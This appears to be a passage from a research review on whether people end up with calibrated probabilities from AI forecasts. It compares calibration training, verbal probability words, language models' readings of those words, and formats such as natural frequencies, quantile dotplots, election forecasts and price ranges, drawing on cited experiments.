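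*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module lasting less than an hour in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The module improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training, which could reflect better calibration, better resolution or both.

Feedback on individual answers does not always improve calibration. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments with 610 and 871 people, who judged which of two cities had more inhabitants and stated their confidence. Some received outcome feedback, meaning they learned whether each answer was right. Others also received a score for each answer, based on a rule that rewards honest probabilities, and a summary of their over- or underconfidence after each block. Neither group's calibration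 improved. However, *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) lists several experiments where outcome feedback helped, and others where it made overconfident people underconfident.

Kelly and Mandel's own experiment shows that training that mainly lowers confidence can make underconfidence worse. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. In one task, analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. In the other, they judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Before the course, they were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about their true-or-false judgments. Afterward, they were less confident on both tasks, which improved the calibration of their ranges but worsened their underconfidence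 about the judgments. Analysts who improved more on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. If the course had taught them to monitor their own knowledge, their confidence in the true-or-false judgments should have risen.

Exposure to a cautious AI may carry the same risk. The novices who saw cautious probabilities benefited because their own were too extreme. If they learned only to be less extreme, the same AI probabilities should harm people who are already calibrated or underconfident, such as those analysts on the true-or-false task. Nobody has tested this prediction with an AI. Hegeman and colleagues studied one task and one AI in a single session of about an hour, so their study doesn't show whether the improvement would last until the next day or carry over to other judgments. Kelly and Mandel tested most of their analysts within five days of the course, which is also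 a short interval.

Unlike the most effective training, passive exposure needs no instructor and no record of the learner's past answers. All participants in the blood-cell experiment were warned that confident wrong answers would badly hurt their chance of a bonus, but this general warning wasn't enough to correct their overly extreme answers. The experiment can't show whether passive exposure or training is more effective, because no group received feedback on its own calibration.

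### What the experiment leaves open about beliefs formed with an AI

In the blood-cell experiment, participants gave their own probability for each cell, saw the AI's, and moved on without revising their answer. The experiment therefore measured the beliefs people form alone, not their final beliefs after seeing the AI's forecast. The beliefs they form alone become their initial beliefs the next time they consult an AI.

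The displays could rank differently for final beliefs. A participant who copied the cautious probabilities would have had a reliability of 0.036, almost as bad as the 0.041 that the same group later achieved alone, though with errors in the opposite direction. Copying the calibrated probabilities would have cut it to 0.005. So the display that helped novices most in later unaided judgments would have been the worse one to copy for the cell in front of them.

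Better initial beliefs might still lead to better final ones. In the earlier arithmetic, an over-extreme user who multiplied their odds by the AI's scored 0.227, compared with 0.16 for adopting its forecasts. If this user became less extreme by as much as the group that saw cautious probabilities, they would say about 83% where they used to say 95%, and would score 0.156. That is slightly better than adopting the forecasts, and it requires no new knowledge about the events. Real users rarely multiply odds, so this only illustrates how much over-extreme initial beliefs can worsen final forecasts.

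*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) provides some evidence that people use an AI more sensibly when their own confidence is better calibrated. The study calibrated some participants' confidence in their initial predictions. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than other participants to choose the answer held with more confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's. But their overall rates of agreeing with the AI and switching to its answer were not significantly different. These measures don't show whether participants' final beliefs were well calibrated.

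## Do users read words such as "likely" as the AI means them?

Experiments on AI advice usually show people a percentage or a verdict, but chatbots often express uncertainty in words such as "likely" or "almost certain". The model picks a phrase to fit its estimate, and the reader turns the phrase back into a probability. Readers disagree so much about what these phrases mean that words alone would leave many of them miscalibrated, even if the AI's estimates were perfect.

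### How far readers disagree

Researchers mainly ask people which number a phrase such as "likely" means to them, or put the phrase in a report and ask which probability its author had in mind. Some also ask people to rate how well each of a series of probabilities fits the phrase. The ratings form a curve, called a membership function, that peaks at the phrase's most typical meaning for that person and is wider for vaguer phrases. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reviews this research and reports that "possible" spanned 63 percentage points for some physicians.

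People's average readings of these words usually look sensible, but individual readings vary widely. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports. On average, they took "likely" to mean 73% and "unlikely" to mean 29%, with standard deviations of 13 and 21 points. Readings of "possible" vary even more. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

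This spread damages calibration even when the average reading is right. Suppose an AI says "likely" only about events that happen 73% of the time, and readers believe whatever number they take the word to mean. Their average belief is exactly right, but their average reliability (calibration error) is 0.13², or 0.017. That is three quarters of the half-mover's 0.0225, which came from moving from 50% to 65% when the right answer was 80%. For "unlikely", the same calculation gives 0.043, nearly twice the half-mover's error. Some of Wintle's participants saw numbers next to the phrases, which narrowed the spread, so readers who see only the words would probably do worse.

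Words also distinguish fewer probabilities than numbers do. Dhami and Mandel report that people typically use no more than about ten probability phrases. Suppose an AI's forecasts are spread evenly between 55% and 80%, the range that US intelligence agencies assign to "likely", and it describes them all with that word. A reader who gives every event the average probability is still calibrated but can't tell the 55% events from the 80% ones, which lowers resolution by 0.25²/12, or about 0.005. This loss is less than a third of the calibration error caused by disagreement about what "likely" means.

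Coarse wording matters more for rare events. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review that drew on 24 studies of how people interpret such words, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. Someone who reads that a 1-in-1,000 side effect is rare and takes that to mean 10% overestimates the risk a hundredfold.

People also assign higher probabilities to the same phrase when the event is common or has serious consequences. In one study that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were equally common. One explanation is that listeners expect speakers to soften bad news. They may expect the same of a chatbot, even if it isn't softening its wording.

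### Attaching numbers to the words

Intelligence agencies have tried to standardize phrases such as "likely" by publishing scales that give each one a range of probabilities. Wintle and colleagues tested the US scale with four groups of participants. One group saw only the phrases, one could click a link to the scale, one could hover over a phrase to see its range, and one saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Everyone gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability that the writer meant.

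Only the brackets helped much. The researchers measured the overlap between each participant's range and the official one. For example, a range of 1–15% for "very unlikely" shares 10 points with the official 5–20%, and the two together span 19 points, so the overlap is 53%. The overlap averaged 32% with words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the hover text and 66% with brackets. About half of the people who had the link or the hover text never used it. Those who clicked the link looked at it for only two of the eight sentences on average.

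The experiment had no group that saw numbers without words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, added one in an experiment with 1,202 people. Each participant read a forecast about a hypothetical humanitarian crisis, for instance that it was "likely" that half of a group of civilians would survive. The forecast contained a phrase, a range, or both. Participants had already seen NATO's scale, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. (Some of those who got a phrase alone had seen a version of the scale without numbers, and the table leaves them out.)

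| What the forecast contained | Best estimates inside the official range: Wintle and colleagues | Best estimates inside the official range: Mandel and Irwin |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 59% | 40% |
| Words, with the scale behind a link | 64% | – |
| Words, with the range in hover text | 65% | – |
| Words and a range | 82% | 69% |
| Range alone | – | 69% |

Adding words to the range didn't make people's readings more accurate. The advantage of numbers matters even though people who see "60–90%" only have to repeat it, because that is what a forecaster wants from a reader. About three in ten still gave a best estimate outside the range.

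Words did so badly in Mandel and Irwin's experiment partly because many readers didn't take them to mean a probability above or below 50%. Among people who saw only words, the median reading was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". More than a third of them answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw words with a range and 6% of those who saw only a range. Someone who takes both words to mean 50% loses all the resolution in the forecasts. The scenario may have encouraged this answer, because "half of these civilians" was the nearest thing to a probability in the verbal version. But numbers still did better than words after the researchers excluded everyone who had answered about 50%.

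In both experiments, people reported what they thought someone else meant. Neither experiment involved an AI, and the researchers didn't compare anyone's beliefs with outcomes. The results therefore show how much meaning is lost between a forecaster and a reader, which limits how calibrated the reader can be.

Designers who use both a word and a number should put the number first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and co-authors that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range, as though "unlikely" described something that doesn't happen. When the number came first, this tendency disappeared. Adding a word can also make a precise number less clear. Dhami and Mandel cite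 a study in which patients gave higher estimates of a cancer treatment's side effects when they saw a word such as "common" with the figure than when they saw the figure alone.

### A phrase can sound like advice

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes, an effect psychologists call directionality. "There is a small chance" draws attention to the event happening, while "it is unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of helping as when its effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain", although another group had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

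Directionality also affects how much people trust a forecaster afterwards. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked people to imagine that a financial adviser had given them either a low ("unlikely" or "about a 20% chance") or a high ("likely" or "about a 70% chance") probability that a stock would rise substantially. After learning that they had acted on the forecast and what the stock then did, participants rated the adviser's accuracy, how much blame or credit the adviser deserved, and their future trust in the adviser.

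In experiments with 258 and 601 people, Collins and Mandel found that an adviser's credibility depended on whether a forecast was given in words or numbers only when the forecast was low. If the stock rose after all, an adviser who had said "20%" kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely". If the stock fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" gained more. Collins and Mandel explain that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, which then turns out to be good or bad, while "a 20% chance" is ambiguous as advice. In the second experiment, how clear the implied advice was and whether it proved right strongly predicted credibility. Once the researchers accounted for this, the forecast's numerical error barely predicted credibility.

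This matters for users who judge an AI by experience. If a calibrated AI gives 20% to many events, about a fifth of them will happen. Each of these looks like a failure, and the AI would lose more trust for it if it had said "unlikely" instead of "20%". It would also gain more trust from the events that didn't happen. Words might therefore increase trust overall, but users would be judging the AI's implied advice rather than its calibration. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, because each participant judged only one imaginary forecast.

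Collins and Mandel also asked participants in the second experiment to put a number on each word. "Unlikely" averaged 48%, compared with 29% in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. Wintle's participants had signed up to hear about a research project, while Collins and Mandel, like Mandel and Irwin, recruited from a commercial survey panel. A chatbot's users are probably at least as varied as these two groups, so no single table for translating words into numbers will suit them all.

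### Likely and likely is very likely

People combine forecasts from several sources differently when the forecasts are in words than when they are in numbers. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 people. When two advisers each give a number, people typically average them, so two forecasts of 60% lead to an estimate of 60%. When both advisers say an event is "likely", people are more inclined to conclude that it is very likely, as if the second forecast added to the first.

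Chicago Booth, where Gaertig works, gives figures for one of the studies. Two fictional advisers each said that a stock was "rather likely" to rise, a 7 on the study's 10-point scale. More than 29% of participants rated the chance of a rise at 8, 9 or 10. Only about 10% of those who saw equivalent numbers gave a higher rating than the advisers. The effect also appeared when participants bet money on a football game.

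Averaging forecasts is too cautious when the sources are independent, and counting each one as further evidence is too confident when they share evidence. Forecasts from different chatbots overlap heavily, as Schröder and colleagues found for football matches. Someone who gets "likely" from three chatbots is therefore at more risk of overconfidence than someone who gets 70% from each.

Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, found that the direction of a phrase determines which way people's estimates move when a second forecaster repeats it. To separate direction from probability, they used phrases such as "a chance", which points toward the event happening even though people put its probability at only 42%. In one of their studies, 597 people rated how likely a stock was to rise on a 10-point scale after one analyst's forecast, and again after a second analyst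 repeated it.

| Forecast from both analysts | Average reading of the phrase | Change in rating after the second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Rather likely" | 68% | +1.01 |
| "A chance" | 42% | +0.86 |
| "Not completely certain" | 52% | −0.52 |
| "Rather unlikely" | 27% | −0.66 |
| 60–70% | – | +0.50 |
| 30–40% | – | +0.55 |

People become more optimistic when two analysts both say there is "a chance". If the phrase means 42%, that is the wrong response unless the base rate is below 42%. With a base rate of 50%, two independent forecasts of 42% should lower the estimate to 34%, and two that share all their evidence should leave it at 42%. Numerical forecasts also raised people's ratings, even when the numbers were low, but by less than the positive phrases did, so using numbers doesn't fully solve the problem.

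People can take account of shared evidence when it is obvious. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, asked participants to estimate a tennis pair's chances of winning after hearing from two scouts. Sometimes each scout had watched a different player, and sometimes both had watched the same two players. People moved closer to certainty when the scouts had separate evidence than when they shared it, whether the forecasts were in words or numbers. Estimates were still more extreme overall when the forecasts were in words.

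The Danish physicians studied by Huang and colleagues made no such adjustment when they read that an AI had already used a test result. The tennis version may have been easier because participants could picture exactly what each scout had seen. An interface that lists the evidence behind each forecast might therefore help more than a general statement that two sources overlap, but these experiments didn't test AI forecasts presented that way. The tennis matches were invented, so the researchers couldn't check participants' calibration.

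### What number does a language model attach to "likely"?

*When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (Ballon, 2026) describes a study in the journal *npj Complexity* in which Tang, Shen and Kejriwal asked models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to put numbers on 17 phrases, such as "likely", in dozens of scenarios. The models' answers differed significantly from people's on 13 of the phrases, mostly those in the middle of the scale. People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two thirds, while GPT-4 often gave it about four fifths. The answers matched closely for phrases such as "almost certain".

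If GPT-4 also used "likely" for events it put at 80%, a reader who took the word to mean 67% would underestimate its forecast by 13 points. Similarly, a user who types "likely" in a prompt to mean 67% may get an answer based on 80%.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave for 11 phrases with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people. These models are now several generations old. They ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged 51% among the models and 37% among people.

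Otherwise, the models' numbers for the phrases were slightly higher than people's. The models' figures for "unlikely" and "likely" were about 5 points higher per phrase on average (the two sum to about 96 for the models and 85 for people). The difference was about 4 points per phrase for "improbable" and "probable", and about 1 for "very unlikely" and "very likely".

Petridis and colleagues warn that this could falsely reassure people. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", readers will tend to infer a lower probability than the model means by the word. The evidence that the bias is larger for negative words is weak, although the paper's abstract emphasizes them. The difference in bias between negative and positive words averaged 2 points, was barely significant, and disappeared when the researchers asked the models to explain their answers.

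A bias of 5 points would also add 0.0025 to a reader's reliability, while readers' disagreement about what "likely" means adds 0.017 on average. Teaching models the average human meaning of each word would therefore remove only a small part of the problem.

### Do models use the words consistently?

A model that reads "likely" as 75% doesn't necessarily write "likely" when its estimate is 75%. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a phrase that described it, and then asking in a separate query what number the phrase meant. A model that always answered 50% in the second step would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15, and four of the smaller models were off by more than 25. So the strongest models they tested use the words consistently, but users of a small model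 can't assume that a phrase stands for any particular probability.

That test supplied the number, but in an ordinary conversation the model's wording also has to reflect how often its answers are right. The evidence on this is mixed. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) evaluated 80 models and found that confidence inferred from a model's wording was better calibrated than the percentages the model stated, which is a good reason to pay attention to the wording. But the study scored the wording by converting it into numbers in a uniform way, and human readers don't all interpret the same words alike.

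Ulmer and colleagues analyzed five commercial models and found that how they hedged depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. Calibration errors reached 44%. In some cases, the models' confident and doubtful phrases perfectly matched whether their answers were correct, and in others the models were confident when wrong and doubtful when right. The review also describes a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, which asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers, so a reader who understood every hedge correctly would still have been badly overconfident in the unhedged answers.

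### What hedging does to a chatbot's users

Few experiments have tested whether a chatbot's hedges improve its users' calibration. The most direct is still by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people became better calibrated when a model's wording matched its internal confidence.

The wording of a hedge also affects how much people rely on a model. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work by Kim and co-authors, in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it wrote "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. Neither phrase specifies a probability, so a model's designers could change how much people rely on it without changing the stated level of doubt. A hedge that makes people more cautious improves their calibration only if the model hedges more often when it is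 wrong than when it is right.

In their own experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues used numerical scores and colored highlights instead of hedging phrases. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prewritten answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlights on individual words.

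Highlighting individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for whole answers and for reasoning steps didn't change how often people agreed, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did less checking of their own, such as searching the web. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and the experiment doesn't establish whether people's lower confidence was better calibrated. The researchers deliberately kept whatever scores the methods produced, including overconfident ones, so the experiment tested realistic displays rather than calibrated ones.

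Putting a probability in words instead of numbers can change a reader's decision even when they interpret the words correctly. In a laboratory experiment, people valued options with medium or high chances of success less when they learned the chances in words. The difference remained among people who had translated the words into the intended probabilities, probably because people dislike not knowing the exact odds. A user told that a treatment is "likely" to work might therefore correctly take this to mean 75%, but still turn down a treatment they would have accepted if told "75%". A study that measured only users' final beliefs would miss this effect.

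### When words are still worth using

The case for numbers is strong, but words have some advantages. Dhami and Mandel, who favor precise numbers for important decisions, accept that words may be ideal in most everyday conversation because words are easier and more natural. Speakers can also use words to be polite, to suggest what to do, or to protect their credibility after a mistake. These uses help the speaker, but Dhami and Mandel warn that they can leave the listener less well informed and possibly manipulated. That warning applies to chatbots too, since a chatbot's maker may care more about whether users like its tone than about whether they end up with the right probability.

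Ulmer and colleagues argue for words on the grounds that a machine's numbers can imply more precision than it has. A chatbot that says "73%" may have no basis for distinguishing that from 65%. But rounding to 70% conveys some of this imprecision, and readers differ far less about what "70%" means than about what "likely" means. Numbers are also easier to check, because a user can count how many of the 70% forecasts came true, but would have to decide what probability "likely" stands for before scoring those forecasts.

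Dhami and Mandel report that people with weaker number skills are also worse at interpreting words such as "likely". They therefore find little support for the argument, sometimes made, that forecasts should use words because many users are bad with numbers. In experiments by Wintle and colleagues and by Mandel and Irwin, people with better number skills interpreted the words more closely to their official meanings.

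Short of training a model on its readers' calibration, the simplest improvement is to give the number first and use words only to explain the reasons for it. When a user writes a vague word, Kejriwal suggests that the system ask what the user means or state how it is interpreting the word. A user who sees "I'm taking 'unlikely' to mean about 20%" can correct a misreading before it affects the answer.

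## Do frequencies, charts or ranges work better than a percentage?

No format has clearly beaten a plain percentage at giving people the right probability. Frequencies such as "8 in 10 such cases" help people who have to calculate a probability themselves, and charts made of countable dots make some decisions more consistent. Ranges mostly change how closely people follow an estimate. Very few experiments on these formats have asked users for probabilities and compared their answers with outcomes.

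### Frequencies make the arithmetic easier

Suppose 1% of the women who attend a breast cancer screening have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is:

0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 = 7.8%

Natural frequencies present the same facts as counts from a single population. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses a version in which 100 of 10,000 women have cancer, and 80 of those 100 test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 positive results, or 7.8%, come from women with cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to add two numbers and divide.

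*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) pooled twenty years of research on Bayesian reasoning problems. On average, 4% of people solved a problem stated in probabilities and 24% solved one stated in natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). The 2018 paper also found that many people who got natural frequency problems wrong had translated the counts back into probabilities before calculating.

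In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu's *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (2009) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those with good number skills. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson's *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) reviews evidence that training and visual aids also improve performance, even when the problem uses probabilities instead of frequencies.

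These experiments tested whether people could calculate a probability from a base rate and a test's error rates. A calibrated AI that displays 7.8% has already done that calculation, so rewriting its forecast as "8 in 100 women like her" doesn't save the user any work, though it does make clear which group the number describes.

Counts should help more when an AI gives only a verdict and its error rates, as the AI did in the experiment with Danish physicians. For a physician who initially puts the chance of infection at 50%, the counts would be 50 infected patients, 40 of whom test positive, and 50 uninfected patients, 20 of whom test positive. A positive result therefore means a 40 in 60 chance of infection. An AI given the physician's initial estimate could do this calculation and display 67%.

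### Charts made of dots

When a forecast concerns a quantity, such as the minutes until a bus arrives, a single percentage can't describe it fully. A quantile dotplot shows the whole forecast as a small number of dots, each representing the same probability. A plot with 20 dots divides the forecast distribution into 20 slices of 5% each and places a dot at the median of each slice. Dots with similar values stack up, so the tallest stacks mark the most likely times.

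Readers of a quantile dot plot get probabilities by counting dots. If six of the 20 dots lie before the ten-minute mark, the bus has a 30% chance of arriving within ten minutes. *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, which takes its bus scenario from a 2016 paper by Kay and co-authors, also shows how to work backward from an acceptable risk. Someone willing to miss two buses in 20 counts two dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time marked there.

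In a controlled experiment on bus arrivals, people gave slightly more consistent probabilities with dotplots than with density plots, which show the distribution as a smooth curve. The variance of their estimates was about 1.15 times lower with dotplots, so the standard deviation was about 7% lower. The experiment tested how precisely people could read a chart, not whether their probabilities matched how often buses came.

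In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had participants choose when to leave for the bus in 40 trials. Each participant saw one kind of display, and their payment depended on their choices. The quality of a person's decisions varied less with dotplots (a standard deviation of 3 percentage points) than with a single predicted arrival time (about 7). Cumulative plots, which show the chance that the bus will have come by each moment, did nearly as well as dotplots. Both beat text, whose usefulness depended on which probability it mentioned.

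Fernandes and colleagues' dotplots helped because real people found them easier to use, even though they gave a rational reader no extra information. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that every distribution in the experiment had a different average, so a rational reader who knew the set of distributions could work out all of the uncertainty from the predicted time alone.

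Readers may need some instruction before an unfamiliar chart helps them. In the pilot studies for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants who didn't know quantile dotplots found them fuzzier than density plots. After the researchers explained the dots, people ranked the dotplots as more concrete.

### Do charts help with AI advice?

Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) ran an early study of uncertainty displays for AI advice and gathered mainly qualitative evidence. According to *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), the study showed that such displays can prompt people to reason more analytically. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

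*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test. The researchers asked 445 people to predict someone's income bracket, credit risk or school results from a short description. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with its probability. The prediction alone raised accuracy considerably. Adding the probability raised it a little more, but the extra gain was barely significant (p = 0.049).

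Their second experiment, with 600 people, compared four displays. The AI's probability appeared either as a needle on a scale or as a dotplot, and either as a single value or as a distribution. Neither choice detectably changed people's accuracy or how well their confidence tracked it. The dots may have added little because the event was yes-or-no, so a single number could already describe its probability.

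Marusich and colleagues report that the probability also improved "confidence calibration", meaning that people who gave higher confidence on a five-point scale were more often right. This is closer to resolution than to calibration, since a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't stand for any particular frequency.

Their check on the AI's calibration is also weak. They calculated a Brier score for each case and found that scores below about 0.25 almost always went with correct predictions. But this follows from how the score is calculated. If the AI assigns 51% to the right answer, it scores 0.24, and if it assigns 49%, it scores 0.26. An AI that always assigned 51% to its predicted answer would pass the same check.

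### The chance of winning or the share of the vote

An election forecast can give a candidate's chance of winning, such as 87%, or her expected share of the vote, such as 55%. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 people a forecast of an invented US Senate race in one or both of these forms, then asked them to estimate the candidate's chance of winning and her share of the vote.

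| Forecast shown | Average estimate of her chance of winning | Average estimate of her vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 87% chance of winning | 69.9% | 64.6% |
| 55% of the vote | 59.6% | 56.5% |

The percentage chance was the better format for conveying who would win. If the 87% was calibrated, people who saw it ended up 17 points too low, compared with 27 points for people who saw the vote share. But the percentage also misled people into expecting a landslide. Of those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within a point of it, which suggests they confused the two.

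Showing both numbers helped less than one might hope. People who saw both estimated chances of winning closer to 50% than people who saw only the percentage chance.

The two forms were less equivalent than they were meant to be. An expected share of 55% implies an 87% chance of winning only if the result has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about nine points. Half the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two points. If that margin covered all the uncertainty, the candidate would be almost certain to win. Showing the margin made no difference to people's answers, so most of them probably ignored it.

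Westwood and colleagues worried most about turnout, because voters who think the result is settled may stay at home. They had 1,171 people play a game in which voting cost $1 and each player won or lost $2 with their team. Turnout fell by 3.4 percentage points when the displayed chance of winning moved 20 points further from 50%. The displayed vote share had no detectable effect on turnout.

This doesn't show that the percentage misled anyone. Victory was worth $4 more than defeat, so voting made money on average only for a player with more than a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote. Someone who stopped voting when the result looked settled was using the forecast sensibly. Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that their work can't show whether forecasts decided the 2016 election.

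Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, argue that people misread both chances of winning and predicted vote shares, in opposite directions. During the 2016 campaign, they showed 1,244 people real forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight. People who saw that Hillary Clinton had a 75% chance of winning thought, on average, that the site predicted she would get 61% of the vote, when it predicted 53%. People who saw the vote share thought the site gave her a 59% chance of winning, when it gave her 74%. Participants were estimating the site's forecast, so doubts about its accuracy can't explain the errors.

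Urminsky and colleagues found the same pattern with a jar of 99 red and green marbles, where participants had enough information to work out the exact answer and earned a bonus for accuracy. In another experiment, 418 people could bet up to $5 on a basketball game. When one team was a heavy favorite, people who saw its 91% chance of winning bet $2.39 more on it than on its opponent, while people who saw its predicted 14-point margin bet $1.62 more. When the teams were closely matched, the format made no significant difference.

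The percentage led to the better bets. Each dollar on the winning team paid $3, so anyone who believed the 91% and wanted the highest average winnings should have put all $5 on the favorite. The lesson from both sets of experiments is that an AI forecasting an event should state the probability of the event the user cares about, and give the margin separately if the user needs it.

People's tendency to treat election forecasts as closer to 50% than stated may be partly reasonable. Westwood and colleagues note that real polling error is often about twice the reported sampling error, so forecasters who ignore this will be overconfident. Users can't easily check whether a forecast has this problem. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue, in a paper quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), that presidential elections are too rare to show whether forecasts of them are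 any good.

### Weather forecasts

In experiments that asked people to make decisions from weather forecasts, Joslyn and LeClerc found that people decided better with a stated probability than with a single predicted value. People given a number such as "30% chance" were better able to tell when precautions were needed. They also understood the forecast better and trusted it more, and these benefits weren't confined to the highly educated. Joslyn (2021) summarizes the work in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*.

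Suppose a town can pay $1,000 to salt its roads and avoid a $6,000 loss if they freeze. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%. The manager can make this decision with a percentage, but not with a forecast that the temperature will stay just above freezing, because that forecast could go with a 10% chance of ice or a 40% chance.

Joslyn and LeClerc also used a road-salting task to study the effect of forecast errors. People who saw only a predicted temperature became more reluctant to act as the errors grew, and stating probabilities reduced this effect. One likely reason is that ice looks like a mistake when the predicted low was above freezing, but not when the forecast gave a 30% chance of ice. If so, an AI that states its uncertainty should lose less trust when it errs.

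These experiments measured decisions and trust, not calibration.

### Ranges, and the reasons for them

A range such as "$270,000 to $330,000" for a house price shows users how precise the estimate is. Holstein and colleagues tested how people respond to such a range and whether the source of the uncertainty matters. An estimate may be uncertain because the AI lacks information, for example when it has data on few similar houses, or because the outcome varies by chance, for example when buyers' tastes differ.

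If the AI's forecast is all a user has, their belief shouldn't depend on whether the uncertainty comes from the AI's limited data or from unpredictable outcomes. The source matters when the user has private information. A local agent who knows a type of house that the AI has rarely seen should rely more on their own judgment, but they have no such advantage when the uncertainty comes from unpredictable buyers.

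In the first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a simulated AI's range for each, and revised their estimates. The researchers told half of them that the range reflected missing knowledge and the other half that it reflected variability in the data, and all had passed a test on what this meant. The table shows how far people moved toward the middle of the range, as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate, calculated from the fitted model.

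| Initial estimate | Narrow range (±3%) | Wide range (±90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the range, AI unsure because prices vary | 87% | 57% |
| Outside the range, AI unsure because it lacks knowledge | 86% | 42% |
| Inside the range, either reason | About 30% | About 25–33% |

People relied less on wider ranges, as they should. The difference in reliance between the two reasons for doubt could be due to chance. In a second experiment with another 80 people, some saw only a range and others also saw separate ratings for missing knowledge and variability. The two groups moved almost equally far toward the advice on average (48% and 45%). Those who saw the separate ratings rejected the advice more often when either kind of uncertainty was high, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

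People changed their estimate much less when it was already inside the range. They seem to have only checked whether it was in the range, and people who judged faces similarly ignored a verdict that agreed with them. That wastes information if values near the middle of the range are more likely than values near its edges.

It is harder to say whether it was a mistake here, because the simulated ranges were unusual. Holstein and colleagues shifted the middle of each range away from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty, so the true price was never in the middle but seems always to have fallen inside the range. A calibrated AI's ranges would sometimes miss the true price, at the rate their stated confidence implies. Participants also gave a single price each time, so the experiments measured reliance, not calibration.

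Ranges don't always reduce reliance outside the laboratory. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. It found that different ways of showing the uncertainty affected trust and reliance differently, and the results only partly supported the expectation that ranges would lower both. Drivers relied on the tool more when they felt they had earned at least as much as it estimated, which depends partly on luck.

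### Reading a forecast and weighing it

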